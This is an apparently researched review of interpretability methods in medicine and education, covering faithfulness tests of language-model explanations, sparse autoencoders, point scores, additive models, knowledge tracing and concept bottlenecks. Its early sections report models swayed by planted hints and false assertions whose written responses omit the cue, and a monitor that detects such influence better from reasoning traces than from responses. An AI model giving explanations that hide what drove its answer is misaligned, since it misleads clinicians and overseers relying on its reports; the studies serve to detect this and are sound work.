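Across six models and 150 questions, deleting a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But easy questions also tend to contain several clues to the same answer, which could produce the same pattern.

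The answers also changed about 22% of the time, averaged over the six models, when the researchers reworded the questions but tried to keep the clinical content the same. That is almost as often as when they deleted a cited concept, so some of the 23.3% is probably noise. The test is more informative for MedGemma and DeepSeek-R1, whose answers changed more than twice as often after a deletion as after a rewording.

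*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 86% to 92% of 100 exam questions correctly. Blanking out the passage behind a reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

### Planting a hint

Adding hints to questions avoids the problem of redundant evidence. If a hint moves many answers to the option it names, it had an effect, and researchers can check whether the explanations mention it. Afolabi and colleagues added lines such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong. ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. These counts come from a keyword search, which may have missed subtle mentions. Always placing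 the correct answer at B in the worked examples did not push the models towards B.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) used 8,627 questions to compare two kinds of misleading cue: a made-up clinical claim supporting a wrong option, and an assertion that the option was correct. The assertion misled all three models tested more than the false evidence did. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% after false evidence. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while one attributed to the patient raised it by 4.

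The researchers also separated the reasoning trace, which a model writes before answering, from the response that a user sees. Developers of leading commercial models generally withhold the full trace. On a subset of 1,153 questions, between 73% and 93% of responses didn't mention the assertion, depending on the model, and between 10% and 54% didn't mention the false evidence. The two models with open traces omitted the cue from only 2% to 19% of their traces. Between 61% and 88% of the responses that omitted the assertion had chosen the wrong option it named, so the omission didn't show that the model had ignored it.

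The trace is a much better record than the response, though some traces also omit the cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which a small DeepSeek model had reached the planted answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without the cue, and let the model finish. When the cue had been false evidence, roughly the first third of a typical trace was enough to produce the planted answer half the time, but when it had been a bare assertion, it took nearly three-quarters of the trace. Written reasoning can therefore help cause an answer without mentioning the cue that influenced it.

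A hospital could have a second model check the first model's reasoning traces or responses for signs of outside influence. When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean answers, such a monitor caught 78% of the corrupted decisions when it read one open model's traces, but no more than 32% when it read any model's responses. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the monitor's instructions after studying the same data. Without those instructions, it caught 46%.

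### Editing the question and the reasoning

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. It correctly chose acetazolamide. They then changed the question to chronic mountain sickness, which is a different condition. The model's new reasoning was still about acute mountain sickness, and its answer stayed the same.

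Across 11 open models, 72.9% of edits to a patient's age or sex, the severity of a condition, or the presence of a symptom changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. An unchanged answer is often fine, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions did not reject the original answer to 98.5% of them. It is more worrying that the new detail appeared in the reasoning only about one time in ten.

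The researchers also deleted steps from the reasoning, replaced key words or cut it short, then let the model continue. Accuracy barely changed in most of the 14 models they tested this way, which included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer, but they add that it can still be useful to a reader.

This seems to conflict with the result from the transplanted traces, but the model had different information in the two experiments. In Xu and colleagues' test, it could still see the question, so it could work out the answer again despite the damaged reasoning. In the transplant test, the cue was gone, so it could affect the answer only through the trace. The open models that Xu and colleagues tested were also small, and exam questions may not require much written reasoning.

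### Knowledge tracing in prose

All of these tests used medical questions. In education, Karbasi's dissertation on tutoring systems, *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes ReasonKT, which replaces the hidden calculations of deep knowledge tracing with written reasoning. A general language model receives a student's past answers and the next question, then writes out its reasoning and a probability that the student will answer correctly.

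One student had answered 19 + (−15) and 9 + (−8) correctly, and the next question was (−10) + (−8). The trace contained the two correct answers, a remark that adding two negative numbers was slightly different, and a 0.95 probability of a correct answer. A teacher could follow that reasoning and disagree with it, but could not do the same with DKT's internal state.

On ten students from each of three data sets, ReasonKT's AUC was between 0.61 and 0.64, well below what trained models usually achieve. For one student it was 0.155, so the model mostly ranked that student's answers backwards. Karbasi read the traces without testing whether they drove the predictions, and calls them "inspectable rather than automatically faithful". One could test this by deleting the two correct answers and checking whether the 0.95 falls. An essay grader could be tested similarly by adding a note that another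 reader gave the essay a low score, then checking whether the grade drops and whether the rationale mentions the other reader.

### Putting another model's calculation into words

A language model can also explain a prediction that a conventional model made. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for diagnosing diabetes in which a language model rewrites LIME's output using medical references. The language model can also make and explain its own prediction, but the system shows that explanation only if the two predictions match, which they did for 82% of test patients. However, two models can agree for different reasons. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time and shared only about 9% of their cited concepts.

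Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, trained a small language model to produce both the estimate and the explanation. They began with a conventional model that estimated how much advanced maths courses would raise each American student's chance of enrolling in a four-year college. Another method split every estimate into an average and the contributions of the student's characteristics. For one student the result was:

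0.229 (average) − 0.046 (private school) − 0.041 (strong maths results) + 0.038 (lower socioeconomic status) + 0.031 (expects to complete a bachelor's degree) − 0.016 (maths results combined with school climate) + 0.020 (unexplained) = 0.215

A larger language model turned these figures into prose, and an automatic audit rejected any text with wrong or invented numbers. The small model then learned to generate the estimate, the breakdown and the prose from a student's profile alone. It runs on a laptop, so a school wouldn't have to send student records anywhere.

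For 1,834 new students, 98.8% of the explanations passed the audit. However, the audit compares the prose with the small model's own breakdown, which may be wrong. The small model's estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the original model's, and the two models had the same top reason for 81% of students. The original model recommended against the courses for 34 students, while the small model recommended the courses to everyone. Their recommendations still matched for 98.1% of students because the original model also recommended the courses to nearly everyone.

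In one set of simulations, where the true effects were known and the treatment would harm few students, the small model recommended the treatment to every student it would harm. Yet 99.8% of the model's explanations passed the audit. Pan and colleagues' results support their conclusion that fluency is not evidence of correctness.

### Splitting internal activity into features

The other approach is to examine what happens inside the network. Individual units are hard to interpret, probably because of superposition, the storing of more features than there are units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the features again. It takes the activity x of one layer and computes

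z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The list z is usually longer than x. In *SCALE* (2026), a method for explaining models of cancer slides, z has 12,288 entries and x has 1,536. Training adjusts the weights so that x̂ stays close to x while most entries of z are zero. Each entry of z is then a candidate feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction in the layer's activity.

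The small network that stored five features as the corners of a pentagon shows how this works. If its two numbers are 0.31 and 0.95, their overlaps with the five arrows are 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative values to zero leaves only the second feature active, at 0.69, and W₂ scales it back to its original size. In a real network nobody knows the arrows in advance, so training has to find them, and different training runs can find different sets.

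Researchers also need to name each feature. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports, in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025). For each feature, they gave GPT-4o examples that strongly activated the feature and examples that didn't activate it, and asked GPT-4o to describe the difference. They then tested each description by having a language model use it to predict whether the feature would be active on each of up to 200 new examples.

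Some descriptions worked very well, including those for chest tubes, a twisted or calcified aorta, and the word "however" in a report. But only 288 of 16,384 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5, and 46% scored below 0.5. Some of these low-scoring features may have meanings that the method missed, because GPT-4o was given only the text that accompanied the X-rays.

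### Switching features on and off

A good description shows what a feature responds to, but the model may not use that feature for anything. Bouzid and colleagues therefore switched features on by adding their directions to MAIRA-2's internal activity while it generated reports. Switching on the feature for fluid around the lungs changed one report from "No pleural effusion" to a small effusion on the left, as expected, but also added a possible partial lung collapse.

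Side effects like this were common. Across the tested features, switching one on caused more unrelated changes than intended ones, and about 35% of reports didn't change. No feature caused only the intended change in more than 11.3% of reports. A feature described as "immediate notification of findings by telephone" added a collapsed lung to one report. The autoencoder may have failed to separate the concepts, or the researchers' way of switching features on may have been too crude. *SCALE* adjusts patterns of features together, because a single tissue pattern may depend on several features.

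The strongest result comes from prostate cancer, which pathologists grade by the shapes of the glands, using patterns numbered 3 to 5. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, trained an autoencoder on the activity of a large pathology model. They then used pathologists' outlines of six gland and tumour shapes to name 69 of the autoencoder's 2,048 features. Without further training, the features for cribriform (sieve-like) glands detected these glands in biopsies from another hospital with an AUC of 0.849.

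The grading network reads all 2,048 features, so the researchers could set the named ones to zero and measure how the grade changed. Predictions of the corresponding pattern fell by between 49% and 98%. Removing almost any features might disrupt a network, so they also removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched for size and activity. Each random set had a smaller effect. This is direct evidence, which a heat map can't provide, that the grader depends on features with recognisable names.

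The explanation is still partial. The grader also uses 1,979 unnamed features, and for at least one pattern, about half of the predictions remained without the named ones. The method also does not explain how the pathology model turns pixels into features. Results were also incomplete in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, where ten features recovered at most 87.8% of a model's performance on later tasks.

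No sparse autoencoder appears to have been used in patient care or in a classroom. Zafeiriou and colleagues worked with public collections of slides, and Bouzid and colleagues with archived X-rays and reports. ReasonKT has run only on old student records. Pan and colleagues built a dashboard and a chat assistant for their small model, but tested it on survey data without any counsellors or students using it.

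## Can an interpretable model match a deep one on records and test answers?

An interpretable model can often match a deep one if the inputs already have names, such as a laboratory value, an attendance count or a right or wrong answer. On patient records, interpretable models have performed about as well as opaque ones, though few of the comparisons included a deep network. On student answers, the results are more mixed and depend on the amount of data and on which simple model the researchers chose. Three interpretable designs work on these inputs: point scores, additive models and Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT).

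### Points that a doctor can add up

Some critically ill patients have seizures that only an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, can reveal. Continuous recording is expensive, so hospitals need to know which patients to monitor for longer. A point score called 2HELPS2B helps them decide. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, list its six items:

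| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may be seizures | 2 |
| Periodic discharges or rhythmic slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent periodic discharges on both | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| A history of seizures | 1 |

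The total runs from 0 to 7. QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score* gives the risk of a seizure within 72 hours for each total:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

A patient with a history of seizures and periodic discharges on one side scores 2, so the risk is 27% and the recommended monitoring time is 24 hours. If a colleague thinks the discharges are an artefact of the recording, both doctors can see that the score falls to 1, the risk to 12% and the monitoring time to 12 hours.

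The risks come from a standard formula that turns any total into a probability. For 2HELPS2B, the published figures fit

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − score))

Each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

Panels of experts have often chosen the points in medical scores by hand. Others have fitted a statistical model and rounded its weights, which can spoil the predictions. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe the method behind 2HELPS2B, which searches for the best whole-number points directly. It minimises

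average prediction error + λ × number of items with non-zero points

where λ is the price of putting one more item on the form. The search is hard. If each of 20 candidate items can have any whole number of points from −10 to 10, there are more than 10²⁶ possible scores. The algorithm rules out most of them without trying them, and can prove that no better score of the same form exists for the training data. If even the best score predicts badly, its designers then know that they have made the form too restrictive.

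HealthDay's *2HELPS2B model identifies seizure risk in critically ill* (2017) reports an AUC of 0.819 on 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 2.7 percentage points. This gap needs to be read alongside the AUC, because a score that gave every patient the average risk would have almost no gap but an AUC of 0.5.

Hsiao and colleagues applied the score to shorter, routine recordings at a hospital in Taiwan. Seizures followed 12% of the recordings with a score of 1 and all of those with a score of 4 or more, though only five recordings scored that high. Every patient who had a seizure within 24 hours had scored at least 1.

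However, the score is easy to follow partly because someone trained to read an EEG has to do the hardest part, recognising the patterns, before anyone can add up the points.

### One curve for each feature

A point score treats most inputs as present or absent. An additive model can also use the exact value of a measurement such as age or temperature. It gives each feature a curve, reads off the patient's position on every curve and adds up the results:

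log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The left side is the log-odds, a way of writing the probability p that lets contributions add up without pushing p below 0 or above 1. The term β₀ is the baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fⱼₖ is a small table or heat map for a pair of features that interact.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such a model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. About one in ten did, which corresponds to a baseline of −2.2 in log-odds. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds about 1. For a patient with both who is otherwise average, the total is −0.85, a 30% risk of death. The model calculates the risk by adding these contributions, so they are necessarily faithful to the calculation.

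Explainable boosting machines are a widely used version of this design. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how they are trained. The algorithm fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors using one feature, moves to the next feature, and repeats the cycle many times. All the trees for a feature add up to a single curve. The algorithm then searches for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error, and averages the results over several samples of the data.

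The pairs matter because single curves cannot represent an interaction. The two-input network from earlier, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is present, would get two flat curves, but one pair table captures it completely. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 pairs, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. If three features matter only in combination, this kind of model will miss their combined effect.

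### How asthma came to look protective

In the mid-1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could predict deaths from pneumonia. The idea was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight.

Another team member built a less accurate model made of readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the doctors about this rule, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma such a serious risk that hospitals admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked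 so well that fewer of them died than average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

The rule was therefore accurate about patients who had received this care, but the project's purpose was to use the predictions to decide who should receive it. Relying on a model that rated asthma as protective could have led hospitals to send these patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

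The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthma patients, but they decided against using the networks because they did not know what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also get more intensive treatment and so look safer than they are. The team chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma directly.

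Two decades later, the additive model found the asthma pattern again in data on 14,199 patients. This time the pattern was a visible term, which an expert could set to zero or redraw so that asthma raised the predicted risk. The other curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed protective, perhaps for the same reason. The original project had missed both patterns. The heart rate curve revealed that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as 0.

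The case is a good argument for readable models, but it is sometimes overstated. Nobody was harmed, since the networks never went into use, and nobody showed that they had learned the asthma rule. The researchers could have checked by adding or removing asthma in patients' records and rerunning the network. But they would have needed to suspect asthma first, whereas someone reading the curves can find a problem they were not looking for.

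The repair also requires an expert's estimate. Setting the asthma term to zero stops it from lowering the predicted risk, but the data cannot show how much asthma should raise the risk for a patient who stays at home. The records contain few such patients, and withholding treatment to find out would be unethical.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing by hand

BKT, the small knowledge-tracing model, assumes that a student either has or has not mastered a skill. It keeps a running probability of mastery and updates it after every answer. Suppose that the probability is 0.40 and that the other three parameters are:

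- slip, the chance that a student who has mastered the skill answers wrongly: 0.10
- guess, the chance that a student who hasn't mastered it answers correctly: 0.20
- learning, the chance of mastering it through one practice question: 0.15

If the student answers correctly, there are two possible reasons. Either the student had mastered the skill and didn't slip (0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36), or hadn't mastered it and guessed (0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12). The new probability q is the first reason's share of the total:

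q = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

A wrong answer could be a slip (0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04) or a lack of mastery (0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48):

q = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48) = 0.08

The student may also have learned something from the question, so the last step is

new mastery = q + (1 − q) × learning

This gives 0.79 after a correct answer and 0.22 after a wrong one. The predicted chance of answering the next question correctly is then 75% or 35%, respectively.

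Tutoring systems typically treat a skill as mastered at a probability of 0.95, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (Sarsa, Leinonen and Hellas, 2021). A second correct answer would take this student to 0.95, just enough to move on. A teacher who found that hasty could see which parameter to question. If the questions are true-or-false, for example, the guess parameter should be about 0.50, and the same two correct answers would give only 0.78. This does not show whether teachers make better decisions with BKT than with deep knowledge tracing (DKT); researchers have tested that in an experiment.

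BKT is simple because it treats every skill separately and ignores differences in students' general ability. The classic version also assumes that students never forget what they have learned.

### Accuracy on patient records

Caruana and colleagues compared their additive models with three other methods on two tasks. The second was to predict which of about 100,000 hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for each:

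| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs was the best or practically tied for the best on both tasks. None of the five models is a neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia data set, so they would score about 0.86, roughly the same as the additive model. The networks had a much larger lead over logistic regression on the project's other data set (0.86 against 0.77), but the paper doesn't report an additive model there.

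More recent evidence on patients is limited. Liyanage and Thayasivam cite a benchmark on a small set of heart-disease records, in which an explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.898, compared with 0.895 for logistic regression, 0.890 for a random forest and 0.851 for XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. Their own run of the boosting machine gave 0.887. The differences among the top three are well within the variation between test runs. The benchmark also comes from the documentation of the software for explainable boosting machines, and it includes no deep network.

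There is fairly good evidence that additive models match boosted trees on patient records, but weak evidence that they match current deep networks. The result may differ for records with long sequences of measurements, where the order of events matters.

### Accuracy on student answers

The 2015 paper that introduced DKT reported an AUC of 0.86 for DKT and 0.67 for BKT on data from the ASSISTments tutoring system. Khajah and colleagues reran BKT on the same data and got 0.73, which closed about a third of the gap. They suspected that the original comparison had calculated AUC differently for the two models, in a way that put BKT at a disadvantage.

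They then extended BKT in three ways that other researchers had already proposed. One extension allows for forgetting, so that recent answers count for more. Another estimates each student's general ability and adjusts the slip and guess parameters to match. The third groups questions into skills automatically, based on how students perform on them.

| Data | BKT with all three extensions | DKT |
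|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments (school maths) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| College engineering | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Middle-school Spanish | 0.85 | 0.84 |

On average, extended BKT and DKT performed about equally well. On the ASSISTments data, adding forgetting alone raised BKT's score from 0.73 to 0.83. Khajah and colleagues concluded that DKT was picking up simple regularities that classic BKT ignores, rather than discovering a hidden structure of knowledge. The extended model still has meaningful parameters, such as a forgetting rate. But building it took more work, because the researchers had to identify each weakness in BKT and find a remedy, while DKT learned the same regularities without anyone specifying them.

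Larger comparisons have been less favourable to simple models. Gervet and co-workers (2020), cited by Sarsa and colleagues, found that logistic regression with richer information about students' past behaviour could outperform deep models. The result depended largely on the size of the data set, with logistic regression doing better on moderate amounts of data and DKT on large ones. That makes sense, because a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters needs many examples to learn what a designer would otherwise build in.

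Sarsa and colleagues rebuilt several deep models from their published descriptions and tested them on seven data sets. The deep models generally did better than the older ones, but not always and not necessarily by much. On some measures, especially plain accuracy, even baselines with little or no predictive value could beat them. For instance, if 80% of answers are correct, a program that always predicts "correct" is 80% accurate, even though a teacher would learn nothing from its predictions.

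Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing*, are harsher, describing simple, interpretable models as "far weaker" than deep ones. They argue that online learning now produces data too large and varied for the older models. That fits the finding about data size, but "far weaker" is too sweeping a judgment on all simple models, given how well extended BKT did.

The choice of simple model makes a big difference. *RegKT* (Girard, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) compared DKT with basic item response theory, which predicts an answer from only two numbers, the student's ability and the question's difficulty. DKT did much better, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.66 on a set of fractions exercises and 0.74 against 0.67 on ASSISTments data. But the basic model is a weak baseline because it assumes that ability never changes, even though students are learning. DKT's 0.74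 is also far below the 0.86 its inventors reported for ASSISTments. Girard and colleagues used only the 500 most common questions and a very small network, and such differences in setup make results hard to compare across papers.

RegKT is a compromise between an interpretable model and a deep one. It is a deep knowledge tracing (DKT) network trained to estimate the student's ability alongside its predictions, with a penalty if the estimate strays from the one that item response theory gives. RegKT did slightly better than DKT on all three sets of real student data, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.84 and 0.77. A teacher could plot the ability estimate over time, but the network doesn't use it to make predictions. It calculates both from the same internal state, so the estimate can look sensible even when a prediction depends on something else.

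*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* proposes a different compromise, InterpretCC, which uses only a few inputs for each prediction. According to the thesis, this gives concise explanations without reducing performance.

### Many models, nearly equal

Why should a simple model ever keep up with one a thousand times its size? Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, offers an argument based on what she calls the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It consists of all the models whose accuracy on a data set is close to the best achievable. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

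1. Data sets are finite and noisy, so they can't single out one best model. Many different models fit about equally well.
2. If there are many such models and they differ enough from one another, some of them are probably close to a simple function.
3. That simple function is then also nearly as accurate as the best model, and people can follow it.

The pneumonia results fit the first step. Five quite different methods had AUCs within 0.015 of one another, and with roughly 470 deaths among the test patients, chance could easily move an AUC by 0.01. Rudin also cites COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors to predict reoffending. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences.

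Rudin's second, more practical argument is that people who can read a model find and correct mistakes in the data, which can improve predictions more than a better algorithm would. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1%, while reinterpreting and reprocessing the data brought significant gains. The misrecorded heart rates in the pneumonia data are the kind of mistake she means.

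The Rashomon argument does not guarantee that a large set of good models includes a readable one, and Rudin herself hedges it with "probably" and "often". For example, Ding and Larson's DKT with random internal weights was almost as accurate as the trained version but no easier to follow. Even if a simple model exists, finding it can take an impractical amount of computing. Someone also has to decide how close counts as "nearly equal". A model with an AUC of 0.83 instead of 0.86 ranks three more pairs in every hundred wrongly, which may or may not be acceptable in exchange for being able to examine how it works.

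Two equally accurate models can make different predictions for the same patients. Suppose each model is right about 800 of 1,000 patients. If they are never wrong about the same patient, they disagree about 400 of them. A hospital that replaces an opaque model with an equally accurate readable one could therefore change the predictions for many patients. The new model's reasoning also doesn't explain the old model's predictions.

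### Where a readable model can mislead

Features that rise and fall together are a problem for additive models as well as for SHAP. Blood creatinine and urea both indicate how well the kidneys work. If the two always rose together, a model that added 0.6 to the log-odds for creatinine and nothing for urea would make the same predictions as one that added 0.3 for each. A doctor who read the first model would conclude that urea doesn't matter, even though the second gives it as much weight as creatinine. Real measurements are less tightly linked, but Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining can change the curves of the others.

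This also complicates repairs. If someone deletes asthma from the inputs and retrains the model, wheezing or chronic lung disease may take over part of its effect. Setting asthma's curve to zero after training avoids this, but leaves any misleading effect those features already had.

Length is another difficulty. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed just the six largest for each of three patients. For one patient with a 93% risk of readmission, those six terms add up to 1.49, but getting from the average risk of 8.9% to 93% takes a total of 4.95. The doctor would see less than a third of the net increase. Four of the six terms also overlap heavily, because they count the patient's hospital stays over three months, six months, a year and all time.

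The model is still exact, and a doctor could check every term given enough time. Caruana and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. But a list of 100 terms is hard to use on a ward round, and a shortened list omits information, as a post hoc summary does.

Readers can easily mistake the curves for causal effects. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect changes in activity or health insurance after retirement. The second might reflect differences in how doctors treat the very old, or it might be noise. Patients who had no blood urea test had a lower risk, probably because doctors ordered the test less often for patients who looked well.

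Whether such a pattern needs correcting depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the uncorrected pneumonia model good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care, but the same asthma curve is dangerous in a model that helps decide who gets that care.

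## Can a model that reads images or essays be built to be interpretable?

The additive model for pneumonia could be readable because hospital staff had already recorded each patient's age, temperature and heart rate. A scan contains only pixels and an essay only words, so an interpretable model for either has to create named inputs before it can add them up. Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built into a vision model without reducing its accuracy. The medical results mostly fit that claim, though some studies found small losses in accuracy. The finished models may not be as readable as they look.

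### Findings first, diagnosis second

In a concept bottleneck model, a network reads the image and scores each finding on a list that people chose in advance. A second, much smaller model then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone.

Suppose a model looks for heart failure on a chest X-ray using three findings, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (present):

score = −3 + 2 × enlarged heart + 2 × fluid around the lungs + 1 × hazy patches

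risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

For one patient, the network gives 0.9 for an enlarged heart, 0.8 for fluid and 0.2 for hazy patches. The resulting score is 0.6, which corresponds to a risk of 65%. A radiologist who thinks the "fluid" is old scarring can change the 0.8 to 0, and the risk falls to 27%. With an ordinary deep network, the radiologist could only accept or ignore the 65%.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays. Their models graded arthritis from ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. One bottleneck model matched the ordinary network's accuracy with about a quarter of the training data.

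Replacing two of the predicted findings with radiologists' recorded readings reduced the error to about 0.3, but this was a simulation in which no doctor worked with the model. Knee arthritis is also a favourable case for this approach, because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade.

*Knee-xRAI* (2026) shows how heavily such a model can depend on one finding. Without the evidence about joint space, the model graded 0% of the most severe cases correctly, down from 88%. A radiologist would expect this, since loss of joint space defines the higher grades. The network can also misread a finding, and a clear rule for combining findings can't correct that. The model was much worse at grading bone spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone, where its agreement with the labels was 0.67 on validation images but 0.10 on test images (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

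### Chest X-rays and lung nodules

Training requires thousands of images with labelled findings, and radiologists' time is expensive. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, avoided most of that cost by searching existing radiology reports for phrases on a radiologist's list, which gave them labels for 11 findings across 40,083 X-rays.

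For this model, a radiologist first marked which diseases can produce which findings, and training then estimated how often each does. Suppose pneumonia produces hazy patches 60% of the time, heart failure 30% of the time, and other causes 10% of the time. A patient with both diseases lacks hazy patches only if none of the three produces them, so the chance of seeing them is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 75%. The model then uses Bayes' rule to calculate which diseases are probable given the findings.

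The bottleneck model's average AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for a network trained to diagnose directly from the image. I don't think this proves that bottleneck models are more accurate.

The only benchmark was one ordinary network, which was fairly weak. The findings and diagnoses were also extracted from the same reports with the same phrase lists, which probably helps a model that predicts one from the other.

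In *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026) built two concept bottleneck models that predict whether a lung nodule is malignant from its size and eight features that radiologists describe, such as a spiky edge. On 2,487 nodules from a hospital that had supplied no training data, the models had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.73. The opaque versions had AUCs of 0.60 and 0.67, but they didn't receive the nodule's size as a separate input, and size alone had an AUC of 0.73.

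The eight features therefore added almost nothing to the accuracy, and the models estimated them poorly. On nodules held out of training, the estimates explained at most 24% of the variation in radiologists' ratings. On the training nodules, one model's estimates explained up to 98%, so a developer who checked only those nodules would have thought the estimates nearly perfect. A doctor would see a list of contributions from features such as "spiculation" and "lobulation", most of them based on poor estimates.

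### Leakage

A finding's score can also carry information unrelated to the finding, a problem researchers call leakage. In the heart failure example, 0.60 and 0.95 both mean that fluid is probably present, but the higher score adds 0.7 more to the total. During training, the network could learn to give the higher score to patients who seem ill for some other reason, such as having been X-rayed with a portable machine.

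In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for it by giving knee models only one of the ten findings at a time. A model that uses only bone spurs, for example, shouldn't do much better than one given the radiologist's own reading of them.

| How the model gets its findings | Error with one finding | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts trained together | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
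| The two parts trained separately | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists' readings | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The models trained in one piece lost little accuracy when nine of the ten findings were removed, so the remaining score must have carried other information about the knee. Training the parts separately largely prevented this, because the network that processed the images was never trained on the arthritis grades. With all ten findings, separate training lowered accuracy by only 0.02.

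Leakage makes corrections risky. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from findings in a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among those findings, so the model's score for tumour grade may also carry information about spread. A doctor who corrects the grade then removes that information too. Koh and colleagues saw something similar when they gave the findings little weight in training, as supplying the true findings made the predictions slightly worse.

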